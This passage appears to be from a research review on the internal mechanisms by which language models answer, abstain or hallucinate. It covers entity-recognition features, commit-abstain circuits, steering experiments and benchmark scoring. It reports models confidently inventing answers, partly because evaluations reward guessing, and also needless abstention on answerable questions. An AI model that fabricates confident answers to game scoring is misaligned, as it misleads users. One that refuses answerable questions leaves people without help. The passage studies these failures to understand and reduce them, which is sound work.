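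*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) found that a handful of neurons, sometimes only one, indicated whether a question was ambiguous, and that steering them shifted models from answering confidently to acknowledging the ambiguity. The signal can therefore affect behaviour, although models often answer as if it were absent. The neurons might represent the existence of two readings or respond to wording that ambiguous questions tend to share. Adding a detail that settles the meaning, while keeping the rest of the wording the same, would help to distinguish these explanations. Only a neuron that tracks the two readings should then stop activating.

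## Questions about people the model does not know

The question "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" is unambiguous, but a model that has learned nothing about Batkin lacks the information to answer it. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained when asked in chat format and guessed pickleball when it had to continue plain text. The words "plays the sport of" nearly always come before the name of a sport, which easily explains the guess. The abstention is harder to explain because some part of the model has to prevent that guess.

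### A default refusal

Lindsey and colleagues traced the features that led to the first word of Haiku's apology. One path ran from features for sports to features that raise the logits for names of sports. A stronger parallel path ran through a group of "can't answer" features and raised the logit for the "I" of "I apologize". These features are usually active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information.

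The "can't answer" features receive input directly from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features further. These unfamiliar-name features respond to the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names, so they also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

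When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weaker than in the Batkin prompt or completely inactive.

A made-up example shows how these parts combine. Suppose that chat format adds 3 to the logit for an apology, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and the only other possible output is the name of one sport, which has a logit of 3. For Batkin in chat format, the apology has a logit of 5 and a probability of 88%. Without chat format, its logit is only 2, and the model names the sport with a probability of 73%. If fully active known-entity features subtract 5, the apology's logit for Jordan falls to 0, and the model names the sport with a probability of 95%.

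To test this account, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed these features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with a word like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The features therefore influence whether Haiku answers, but they don't supply the answer.

Some results fit less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku abstain, perhaps because the known-entity features were still suppressing the "can't answer" features. Most of the interesting effects also required much stronger activations than the original prompts produced. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

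### A familiar name and a missing fact

If recognising a name is enough to suppress the default, a model should make things up about people it recognises but knows little about. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The guess was plausible, since Karpathy works on the same subject. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

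The known-answer features were inactive for Batson, and activating them made Haiku invent a paper. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually made Haiku decline to answer.

The made-up example shows why even weak recognition can lead the model to name a paper instead of apologizing. If Karpathy's name activates the known-entity features at 60% of full strength, they subtract 3 from the apology's logit of 5. That leaves the apology at 2, so the model names a plausible paper, which has a logit of 3. This calculation does not depend on whether the model can recall a paper that Karpathy wrote.

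The intervention is good evidence that recognition allowed Haiku to answer, but it doesn't explain why the answer was wrong. Suppressing the same features would probably also prevent many correct answers, as it did for Jordan. This is also a single case. A broader test would be to ask Haiku about hundreds of researchers and check whether it invents papers most often for those whose names activate the known-entity features but whose work it can't describe when asked in other ways.

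### Features for known and unknown names

Haiku's weights are private, but researchers had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, whose weights are public. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They asked the models to complete facts about each one, such as the director of a film. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, which probably included many cases like Karpathy's.

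They then used existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see which features were active at the last token of each name. Each feature's score for known names was

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active for 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. To find general features, the researchers looked for those with the highest minimum score across players, films, cities and songs.

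In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The best features for all four categories were in the middle layers. The top unknown-name feature responded to altered titles, such as "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the small Gemma model, the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of the titles and the known-name feature for 6%. The unknown-name feature was active more often, as it should be for new songs, but it missed nearly half of them. The model may have treated some titles as familiar because they consist of ordinary phrases or repeat the title of an older song.

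The features might also reflect only how predictable the tokens in a name are, since the end of a famous title is easy to guess from its beginning. On ordinary web text, the correlation between the features' activity and the probability of the token was below 0.07 in all three models tested, but tokens that activated the unknown-name features tended to be somewhat less predictable than average. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose tokens are equally predictable.

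### Steering Gemma towards abstaining or inventing

The researchers then asked the chat version of the small Gemma model 100 questions about unknown items in each category. Adding the unknown-name feature's direction raised abstention to almost 100% in every category. It also made the model abstain when asked about the basketball star LeBron James. Adding the known-name direction lowered abstention only slightly, although in one case it led the model to state a profession and date of birth for Wilson Brown, an invented player.

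This is nearly the reverse of the result for Haiku, where the known-answer features easily made the model invent answers, but the unfamiliar-name features couldn't make it decline to answer. The two studies used different models and different methods for finding features, so they may not have altered equivalent parts of the circuit. Steering strength could also matter. In Gemma, the added vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to, which may have been enough to overwhelm any suppression from known-name features.

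The effect of steering also didn't grow steadily with strength. Without steering, the model answered that a player called Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. With steering at a strength of 200 it abstained, but at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its reply was barely coherent.

Another experiment avoided such large additions by removing the unknown-name direction from the model. If d is that direction, as a row vector of length 1, and W is a weight matrix whose output goes to the residual stream, the altered matrix is

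W′ = W − W dᵀd

This removes the part of each row that lies along d, so no layer can add anything in that direction. Abstention fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction, although the researchers reported random comparisons for steering but not for removal. They found similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-name direction didn't reduce abstention.

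The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. In Gemma, early attention heads combine the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts from there to the position where the model writes its answer. For "Kawhi Leonard", a basketball player, one of the later heads promoted the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of Leonard's teams. The later heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Recognition may therefore contribute to an error like Haiku's both by weakening the default refusal and by retrieving associations that make a wrong answer plausible. Nobody has tested the second possibility on the Karpathy prompt.

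Ferrando and colleagues separately looked for signs of confidence in a particular answer, as distinct from recognition of a name. They compared an earlier Gemma chat model's activations just before right and wrong answers. One feature was more active before wrong answers, and it distinguished them from right ones with a score of about 73%, where guessing would give 50%. In ordinary text, this feature responded to statements that something was unknown or undisclosed. The model's activations thus contained some information about its likely errors even when it didn't abstain.

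### Where the default may come from

The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma, before its developers finetuned it for conversation, yet their features controlled whether the chat version declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that finetuning used a distinction between known and unknown names that the model had already learned. They note that Gemma 2's developers included finetuning examples that encourage the model to decline rather than hallucinate.

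Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how such examples could create a default. When a finetuning question concerns something the model learned in its first stage of training, the model can improve by connecting the question to that knowledge. When it doesn't, the easiest way to reduce the loss L is to learn which replies usually go with unfamiliar questions. The best single distribution of replies, P, is the one that minimises

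Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples

where sᵢ is the target reply or reward for example i. This resembles the constant answer towards which image classifiers drift, except that it depends on the unfamiliar finetuning examples instead of the whole training set.

The researchers tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the target answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached 50% B and 50% C. When the unfamiliar targets were also spread evenly, the predictions approached 25% for each letter.

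The same pattern appeared with short factual questions. A model finetuned on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model finetuned with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar examples instead abstained more often as questions became less familiar. A third model, trained on the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned at random, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Whether a model abstained more on unfamiliar questions therefore depended on which training questions had the "I don't know" target, not how many did.

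Rewards can also set the default, as they did for the network that could abstain on CIFAR-10 images. If a question has four possible answers, and a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −3, a random guess earns −1.75 on average. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining if abstaining also earns −3, but worse if abstaining earns 0. On unfamiliar questions, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed and those trained under the second increasingly abstained, as this calculation predicts.

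For longer replies, such as biographies, Kang and colleagues trained the model with rewards from a second network that scored its factual accuracy. The scoring network can also be wrong about unfamiliar people. One trained on GPT-3.5's replies overrated unfamiliar claims, and using it raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53%. Another was trained on replies from the same base model it was scoring. Most of the unfamiliar examples in those replies contained false claims and had low scores, so the network gave low scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Using it instead raised the share to 64%.

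These experiments show that finetuning can create a default, but they don't identify the circuit that carries it out. Applying them to Haiku also requires an assumption about its finetuning data, which Anthropic hasn't released. The two accounts differ slightly. In Haiku, the default is active in every conversation and recognition turns it off, whereas Kang and colleagues describe a reply that the model learns to give when a question is unfamiliar. Both accounts predict that the model will answer the question about Jordan and apologize when asked about Batkin. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover partly familiar questions, such as the one about Karpathy.

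### Other languages and newer models

A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, repeats the comparison of Jordan and Batkin in English and Arabic, using Gemma's base version. In English, the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan and 3.4% for Batkin. The post then added the 4,697 features that were active only for Jordan to the Batkin prompt. At twice their usual strength, these features raised "basketball" to 12.5% and made it the top answer, but at five times their usual strength they made the output meaningless. In Arabic, the range of strengths that worked was narrower. The probability of the word for "ball", which begins the names of several sports, rose from 18.7% to 28.0% at the usual strength but fell to 5.2% at double strength.

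This is weak evidence about recognition, because the 4,697 features probably include some for basketball itself. Adding them may just have transferred facts about Jordan to Batkin. In Haiku, by contrast, the known-answer features led the model to name a random sport. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt also had no more effect than removing the same number of random features. The post found no default refusal in the base model, which we would expect if finetuning creates the refusal.

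*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve chat models from two families adapted to Polish (Bielik and PLLuM) and two multilingual families (Gemma-4 and Qwen3). The models were tested on the Polish names of 1,200 real people and cities and 240 invented ones. Invented names are a reasonable substitute for obscure ones, since *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare real ones.

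In the largest model of each family, a probe on the last token of the question ranked a real name above an invented one in 86% to 93% of pairs. A classifier that used only the letters in the names did so in 79%, so part of the signal may come from how natural a name looks. Probes trained on Polish questions kept at least 96% of their performance when the question around the name was in English. On names that weren't in their training data, they kept 74% to 93% in Gemma-4 and at least 98% in Bielik. The names were always Polish, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model recognises a person whose name is written differently in another language.

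Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models that ever abstained. Brzezinka subtracted its average activation for unfamiliar athletes from its average for well-known ones, and used the result as a direction for steering at layer 30. With 42 athletes in each group, the rates of abstention were:

| Athletes | Unaltered model | Steered towards familiar | Steered towards unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
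| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

Steering worked in both directions here, unlike in the earlier Gemma model. When steered towards familiarity, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. The added vectors were also much shorter than those of Ferrando and colleagues. The altered activation was

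h′ = h + α(‖h‖ / √3840)d

where h is the original activation, d is the direction with length 1 and α is the strength. Since √3840 is about 62, the strength of 8 that eliminated abstention added a vector only 13% as long as the activation. The strength of −24 that made abstention universal added one 39% as long.

These steering strengths may still be unnatural. Random vectors of the same length made the model's output incoherent, and Brzezinka applied the steering at every token, including tokens in the reply. It would be better to compare the strengths with the usual difference between the model's activations for familiar and unfamiliar names. Brzezinka also notes that the experiment doesn't show that the model's own recognition of a name normally determines whether it abstains.

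A separate direction at layer 44 distinguished abstentions from answers. Steering against it cut abstention about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering towards it had no effect on questions about well-known ones. Separate signals for familiarity and abstention fit the circuit in Haiku. But if the abstention signal worked like Haiku's "can't answer" features, strengthening it should have made Gemma-4 abstain about well-known athletes too.

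Abstention also depended on the subject. Gemma-4-12B abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about real cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, although their activations distinguished real names from invented ones. A model can therefore carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar without using it to abstain. Brzezinka didn't test whether steering could make these three models abstain. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found that models differed when asked to identify people. Some often replied that they didn't know the person, while others always produced a confident biography.

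## Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

The models that recognised invented names never abstained, and a similar problem occurs with unanswerable questions. A model's activations often distinguish answerable questions from ones that can't be answered from the information given, such as a question about a passage that omits the relevant fact, yet the model answers anyway. An explanation has to show why this distinction doesn't change the output.

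### Guessing rates in late 2026

More capable models still guess. The guessing rates below are the hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues defined for AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis runs. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting.

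| Model | Month | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate in the table, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 11% means about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions (0.11 × 42). A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis also lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, which must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from November 2025, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

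### The margin between answering and abstaining

Unlike AA-Omniscience, whose questions all have answers, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. The study tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions with no definitive answer, SQuAD 2.0 includes questions about passages that don't contain the answer, and MuSiQue includes questions that require several documents, one of which is missing.

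The researchers divided each model's vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and all other tokens. They then calculated a margin from the logits for the first token of the reply:

Δ = (highest logit of an answering token) − (highest logit of an abstaining token)

If the margin is positive, the model's most probable first token begins an answer. For one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

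Answerable questions had a higher margin than unanswerable ones in about 81% of pairs (mean AUROC 0.811, where guessing would give 0.5). The AUROC ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. Yet 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, and this share ranged from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

The models also abstained on about 32% of the answerable questions, so they weren't simply too willing to answer. Because the margins for the two kinds of question overlap, any cut-off that prevents more unsupported answers will also cause more needless abstentions.

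### Locating the components

A transformer's final vector is the sum of everything its layers have added, so the margin is also a sum. Let cₖ be the output of component k, which is either an attention head or an MLP, and let u_c and u_a be the output vectors of the best answering and abstaining tokens. Then

vₖ = (u_c − u_a) · cₖ, and Δ = κ + Σₖ vₖ

where κ covers the starting vector and any constants. A component with vₖ = 2 directly raises the margin by 2. The model's last step rescales the whole vector by an amount that depends on every component, so the researchers held that amount fixed.

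These contributions leave out any effect a component has through later layers. To find the components that influence the decision, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training from there in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close every gate.

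If a component makes no difference to the margin, its gate follows the pressure. The researchers call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays above 0.5 despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays below 0.5 despite the pressure to open. They call these components together the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%), and about a quarter of the components in the circuit were MLPs.

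The names are somewhat misleading. Suppose a head adds −3 to the margin on answerable questions and −1 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model towards abstaining on both, but more strongly when the model should answer, so closing its gate improves the decision. The procedure would label this head abstention-promoting, even though it makes the two kinds of question harder to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the difference between a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, not on their sign.

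### Early commitment and late correction

The researchers then added up the contributions layer by layer. The total rose through the first 80% of the layers, both for unanswerable questions that the model answered and for those it correctly declined. It then fell sharply for the declined questions but kept rising for the answered ones until about 90% of the depth, when it began to fall too. The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier than the abstention-promoting ones. By 60% to 70% of the depth, they had appeared at more than twice the rate, but the two rates were nearly equal by the end.

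In this account, the early layers push the model toward answering, and the later layers don't always reverse this. If the early layers add 8 to the margin in favor of answering and the later ones subtract 4.75, the margin is still +3.25.

Amplifying the late components seems mostly to have moved the cut-off between answering and abstaining. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to 3, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 30%, the starting rate in this experiment, to 20%, but abstention on answerable questions rose from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect, by similar amounts. If the late components carried a specific signal that a question was unanswerable, amplifying them should have reduced unsupported answers by more than it increased needless abstentions.

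At extreme strengths, the two types behaved differently. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 10 almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions. Multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by 1,000 still left many unanswerable questions answered, and had almost the same effect as multiplying them by 100. Normalisation explains why the effect levels off. If h is a component's output and R is the rest of the residual stream, then for a very large α

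norm(R + αh) ≈ norm(h)

so increasing α further changes nothing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting components can't guarantee abstention however strong they are.

This asymmetry may also arise because every token that doesn't begin an abstention counts as an answer, even if the model is too disrupted to produce a sensible word. The same scoring rule could explain why ablating the commitment-promoting components, which promote answering, switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, when it should have made the models answer less. Amplifying random components by the same factors would show how much of the effect comes from disruption.

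The commitment-promoting components matter to the decision. Ablating them lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for the same number of random components. Nguyen and colleagues infer that these components separate answerable from unanswerable questions, which is a different role from pushing the model to answer.

A measure based on the first token can also exaggerate the effect of an intervention. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. When the added vector was 0.9 times as long as the activation, 97% of the replies opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals.

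Kazei also found that this model answered by default. Refusals activated a recognisable group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, but Kazei found no feature that marked invented answers in general. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead refuses by default, and recognising a name suppresses that refusal. Llama 3.2 3B seems closer to Haiku, since it declined to answer in 97.5% of the cases where it did not correctly answer a question about events after its training. Early commitment may therefore depend on how developers finetuned a model.

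### Using the circuit to abstain

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable, and had the model abstain when the predicted probability was too low. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, this policy was correct 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for one based on the sign of the margin. The same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit scored about 69%, so the choice of components mattered.

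Most of the improvement from the policy was on answerable questions, where needless abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. The share of unanswerable questions that the policy would have let the model answer fell only from about 30% to 25%, assuming the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the models' original error rates imply.

The policy also worked on HotpotQA and SelfAware, two benchmarks that the researchers hadn't used in training. Across twelve models, including two with 27 and 35 billion parameters, it was on average 6.9 points more accurate than the sign of the margin, and it was more accurate in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For the two larger models, the researchers had to locate the circuit and train the policy again before testing it on the new benchmarks.

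Knowing the circuit gave only a modest advantage over an ordinary detector. HaMI, which trains a classifier on a model's full activations, averaged about 79% on the original benchmarks. The policy's results still support one part of the explanation, that adding the components' contributions into a single margin discards information about whether the question is answerable. Even a linear classifier that weighted each contribution separately gained 10.6 of the 12.2 points.

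### Detecting an invented name without refusing

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in steering experiments with invented names. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B received questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of questions about invented entities.

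Some of this detection required no processing by the model's layers, since the length of the name's input embedding was enough to classify 83% of cases. But the output of one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, so the signal doesn't depend only on whether a name looks invented.

The researchers found a direction that separated invented entities from real ones by taking the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. Adding this direction to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They obtained a second detection direction from the model's output table by subtracting the vectors of confident opening words such as "The" from those of cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". Adding this second direction cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% without causing the model to refuse any of 50 questions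 about real entities.

They then compared each detection direction with a refusal direction, which they also built from the output table. The cosine similarity was −0.06 for the direction built from activations and 0.12 for the one built from opening words. Adding a vector of length 10 along the second of these directions moves the activation only 1.2 along the refusal direction. This small overlap could explain why detection has little effect on refusal, but Llama 3.2 1B had a similar cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about an invented entity. Galeone and colleagues accept that the cosine doesn't predict behaviour and conclude that detection and refusal are separate computations.

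They also tried turning the second detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities. However, the turn may have contributed little, because in a preliminary test with 20 invented entities, the original direction produced 85% refusals and the turned one 90%, a difference of one question.

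Control also seems to depend on where researchers intervene. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature, which came from the middle layers, did control whether the same Gemma model abstained. Galeone and colleagues amplified a similar feature at layer 22 of 26 by up to 50 times without producing more refusals, possibly because the computations that use the feature had already finished by that layer. The latter result shows that a direction can detect invented names without controlling refusal, but not that all directions that detect invented names fail to control it.

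### Recall and truth

Both of these studies concern questions that the model shouldn't answer. A model can also answer an ordinary question wrongly, and its activations may then contain little sign of the error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true.

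A model's wrong answer may be a guess, or it may rest on a real association. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston might complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which has little to do with the name. A model might also write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training data. Haiku's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers was probably of the second kind, since it named a famous paper in Karpathy's field.

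To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model from passing information from the name to later tokens, and measured how much the probabilities of possible answers changed. They called an error associated if this change exceeded the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

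Probes on the final token's activations ranked correct answers and unassociated errors in the right order in 93% of pairs, but in only 69% of pairs when the errors were associated. Ranking by the answer's probability was right in 86% of pairs with unassociated errors and 49% with associated errors, which is no better than chance. A detector tested mainly on obscure subjects could therefore appear to detect falsehood when it is actually detecting the model's lack of knowledge.

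Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting selected errors that depended strongly on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the flow of information from the name, but other measurements also show the similarity. The activations for the name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and altering them affected both in similar ways. Still, 69% is well above chance, so the activations contain some information about truth, or about something correlated with it.

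The distinction also matters for training models to abstain. The researchers finetuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. The latter rate was no higher than the 29.5% for questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors only to 33%.

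### Rewards for guessing

None of these studies explains why training produces models that answer even when their activations suggest that they shouldn't. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks that score an abstention no higher than a wrong answer. Guessing can raise a model's score on these benchmarks but never lower it, so developers who select models by such scores will favour one that guesses over an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

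Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

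p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When told the scoring in this way, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the penalty rose. But they still answered too often at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

The same models also answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, a version of the method improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero.

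Some evaluations now give credit for abstaining. In its October 2026 index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong guesses. If a model knows half the answers and abstains on the rest, each extra guess with probability p of being right adds 10p through accuracy and subtracts 5(1 − p)/0.5 = 10(1 − p) through the guessing rate, so guessing raises the expected score only if p is above one half. But AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of the index, and no other part has a separate weight for abstaining.

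### How incentives and mechanisms fit together

Incentives can explain why a trained model answers or abstains as often as it does, while the circuit studies try to identify which parts of the model produce that behavior. Kang and colleagues' finetuning experiments connect the two, since changing the reward for abstaining changed whether a model guessed on unfamiliar questions. Guessing rates also varied widely across models in late 2026, which suggests that developers' choices matter, but the companies' training methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rewards.

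A direct test would be to finetune copies of one model with different penalties for errors and compare their margins layer by layer. Harsher penalties might weaken the early push towards answering, strengthen the late correction or shift every margin by the same amount. A uniform shift would reduce guessing but increase needless abstention, which was already common in the models Nguyen and colleagues studied.

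Better incentives also can't help a model abstain on the right questions if nothing in its activations separates its errors from its correct answers. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that this is often nearly true of associated errors, but training might strengthen the signal. Kazei compared probes for correct answers with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its wording. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe outperformed the best of these classifiers by 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for Qwen3-4B. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it answered confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the Qwen models describe no such stage. Because the models differ in many other ways, testing this explanation would require finetuning two copies of one model, with such refusals in only one copy's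 training data, and comparing how well probes predict their errors about well-known subjects.

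## Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

Researchers usually explain an error after seeing it. A stricter test of an explanation is to work out a mechanism from familiar inputs, then use it to predict which unfamiliar ones the model will get wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability should meet this standard, so that developers can anticipate failures before releasing a model. Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each of their bracket-matching transformers would follow, while Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers were correct.

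### A price between two bounds

In one of their tasks, Llama 3 8B Instruct answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $8." The right answer depends on two comparisons. If the item's price is q and the bounds are a and b, then

L = (q > a), U = (q < b), and the answer is yes only if L and U are both true

This is a high-level causal model, a short description of the steps a network might take from input to output. The price and the bounds determine L and U, which determine the answer, and the currency symbol has no effect. Huang and colleagues took the model from earlier research on the same task.

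They then replaced the dollar sign with £, which the paper calls a lira sign, and Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The currency doesn't affect the correct answers, so the new symbol must sometimes have disrupted the model's comparisons or led it to answer in another way. Llama's training data almost certainly include many prices with a £ sign, but the researchers still call these questions out-of-distribution (OOD) because they define a shift relative to the mechanism. In their experiments, an OOD input contains a change that is irrelevant to the task but makes the model less accurate.

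### Moving a variable from one question to another

The researchers used interchange interventions to find where Llama stores L and U. These run a network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy part of the source run's activations into the base run. If the copied part holds L, the output should change as the causal model predicts.

Suppose the base question is whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10. L is false and U is true, so the answer is no. The source question is the same but for an $8 item, so L is true. If the researchers copy L from the source to the base, both comparisons are true and the model should answer yes, even though the price in the base question is still $3.

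A variable may occupy only a few directions within an activation vector. Let S be a matrix whose rows are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The altered activation is

r′ = r_base − SᵀS r_base + SᵀS r_source

This replaces the base activation's component along those directions with the source's. The researchers trained S on 10,000 pairs of familiar questions that Llama had answered correctly, until the interventions produced the outputs the causal model predicts. They located L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12, at the whole-number part of the item's price.

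They could then check an unfamiliar question. Suppose Llama answers yes when asked whether an £8 item costs between £5 and £10. If it used the two comparisons, the activations for L should hold the value "true", and copying them into the question about the $3 item should change that answer to yes. The researchers repeat this with several familiar questions, and the score is the fraction that produce the expected answer. A low score suggests that Llama didn't reach its answer by the usual mechanism, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

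The score estimates the probability of an output Y given only the variable V:

P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B)

where B stands for everything else in the activations. Each familiar question supplies a different B, so the average shows whether V determines the answer whatever surrounds it. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation. Unlike an ordinary probe for correctness, it doesn't need examples of wrong answers for training.

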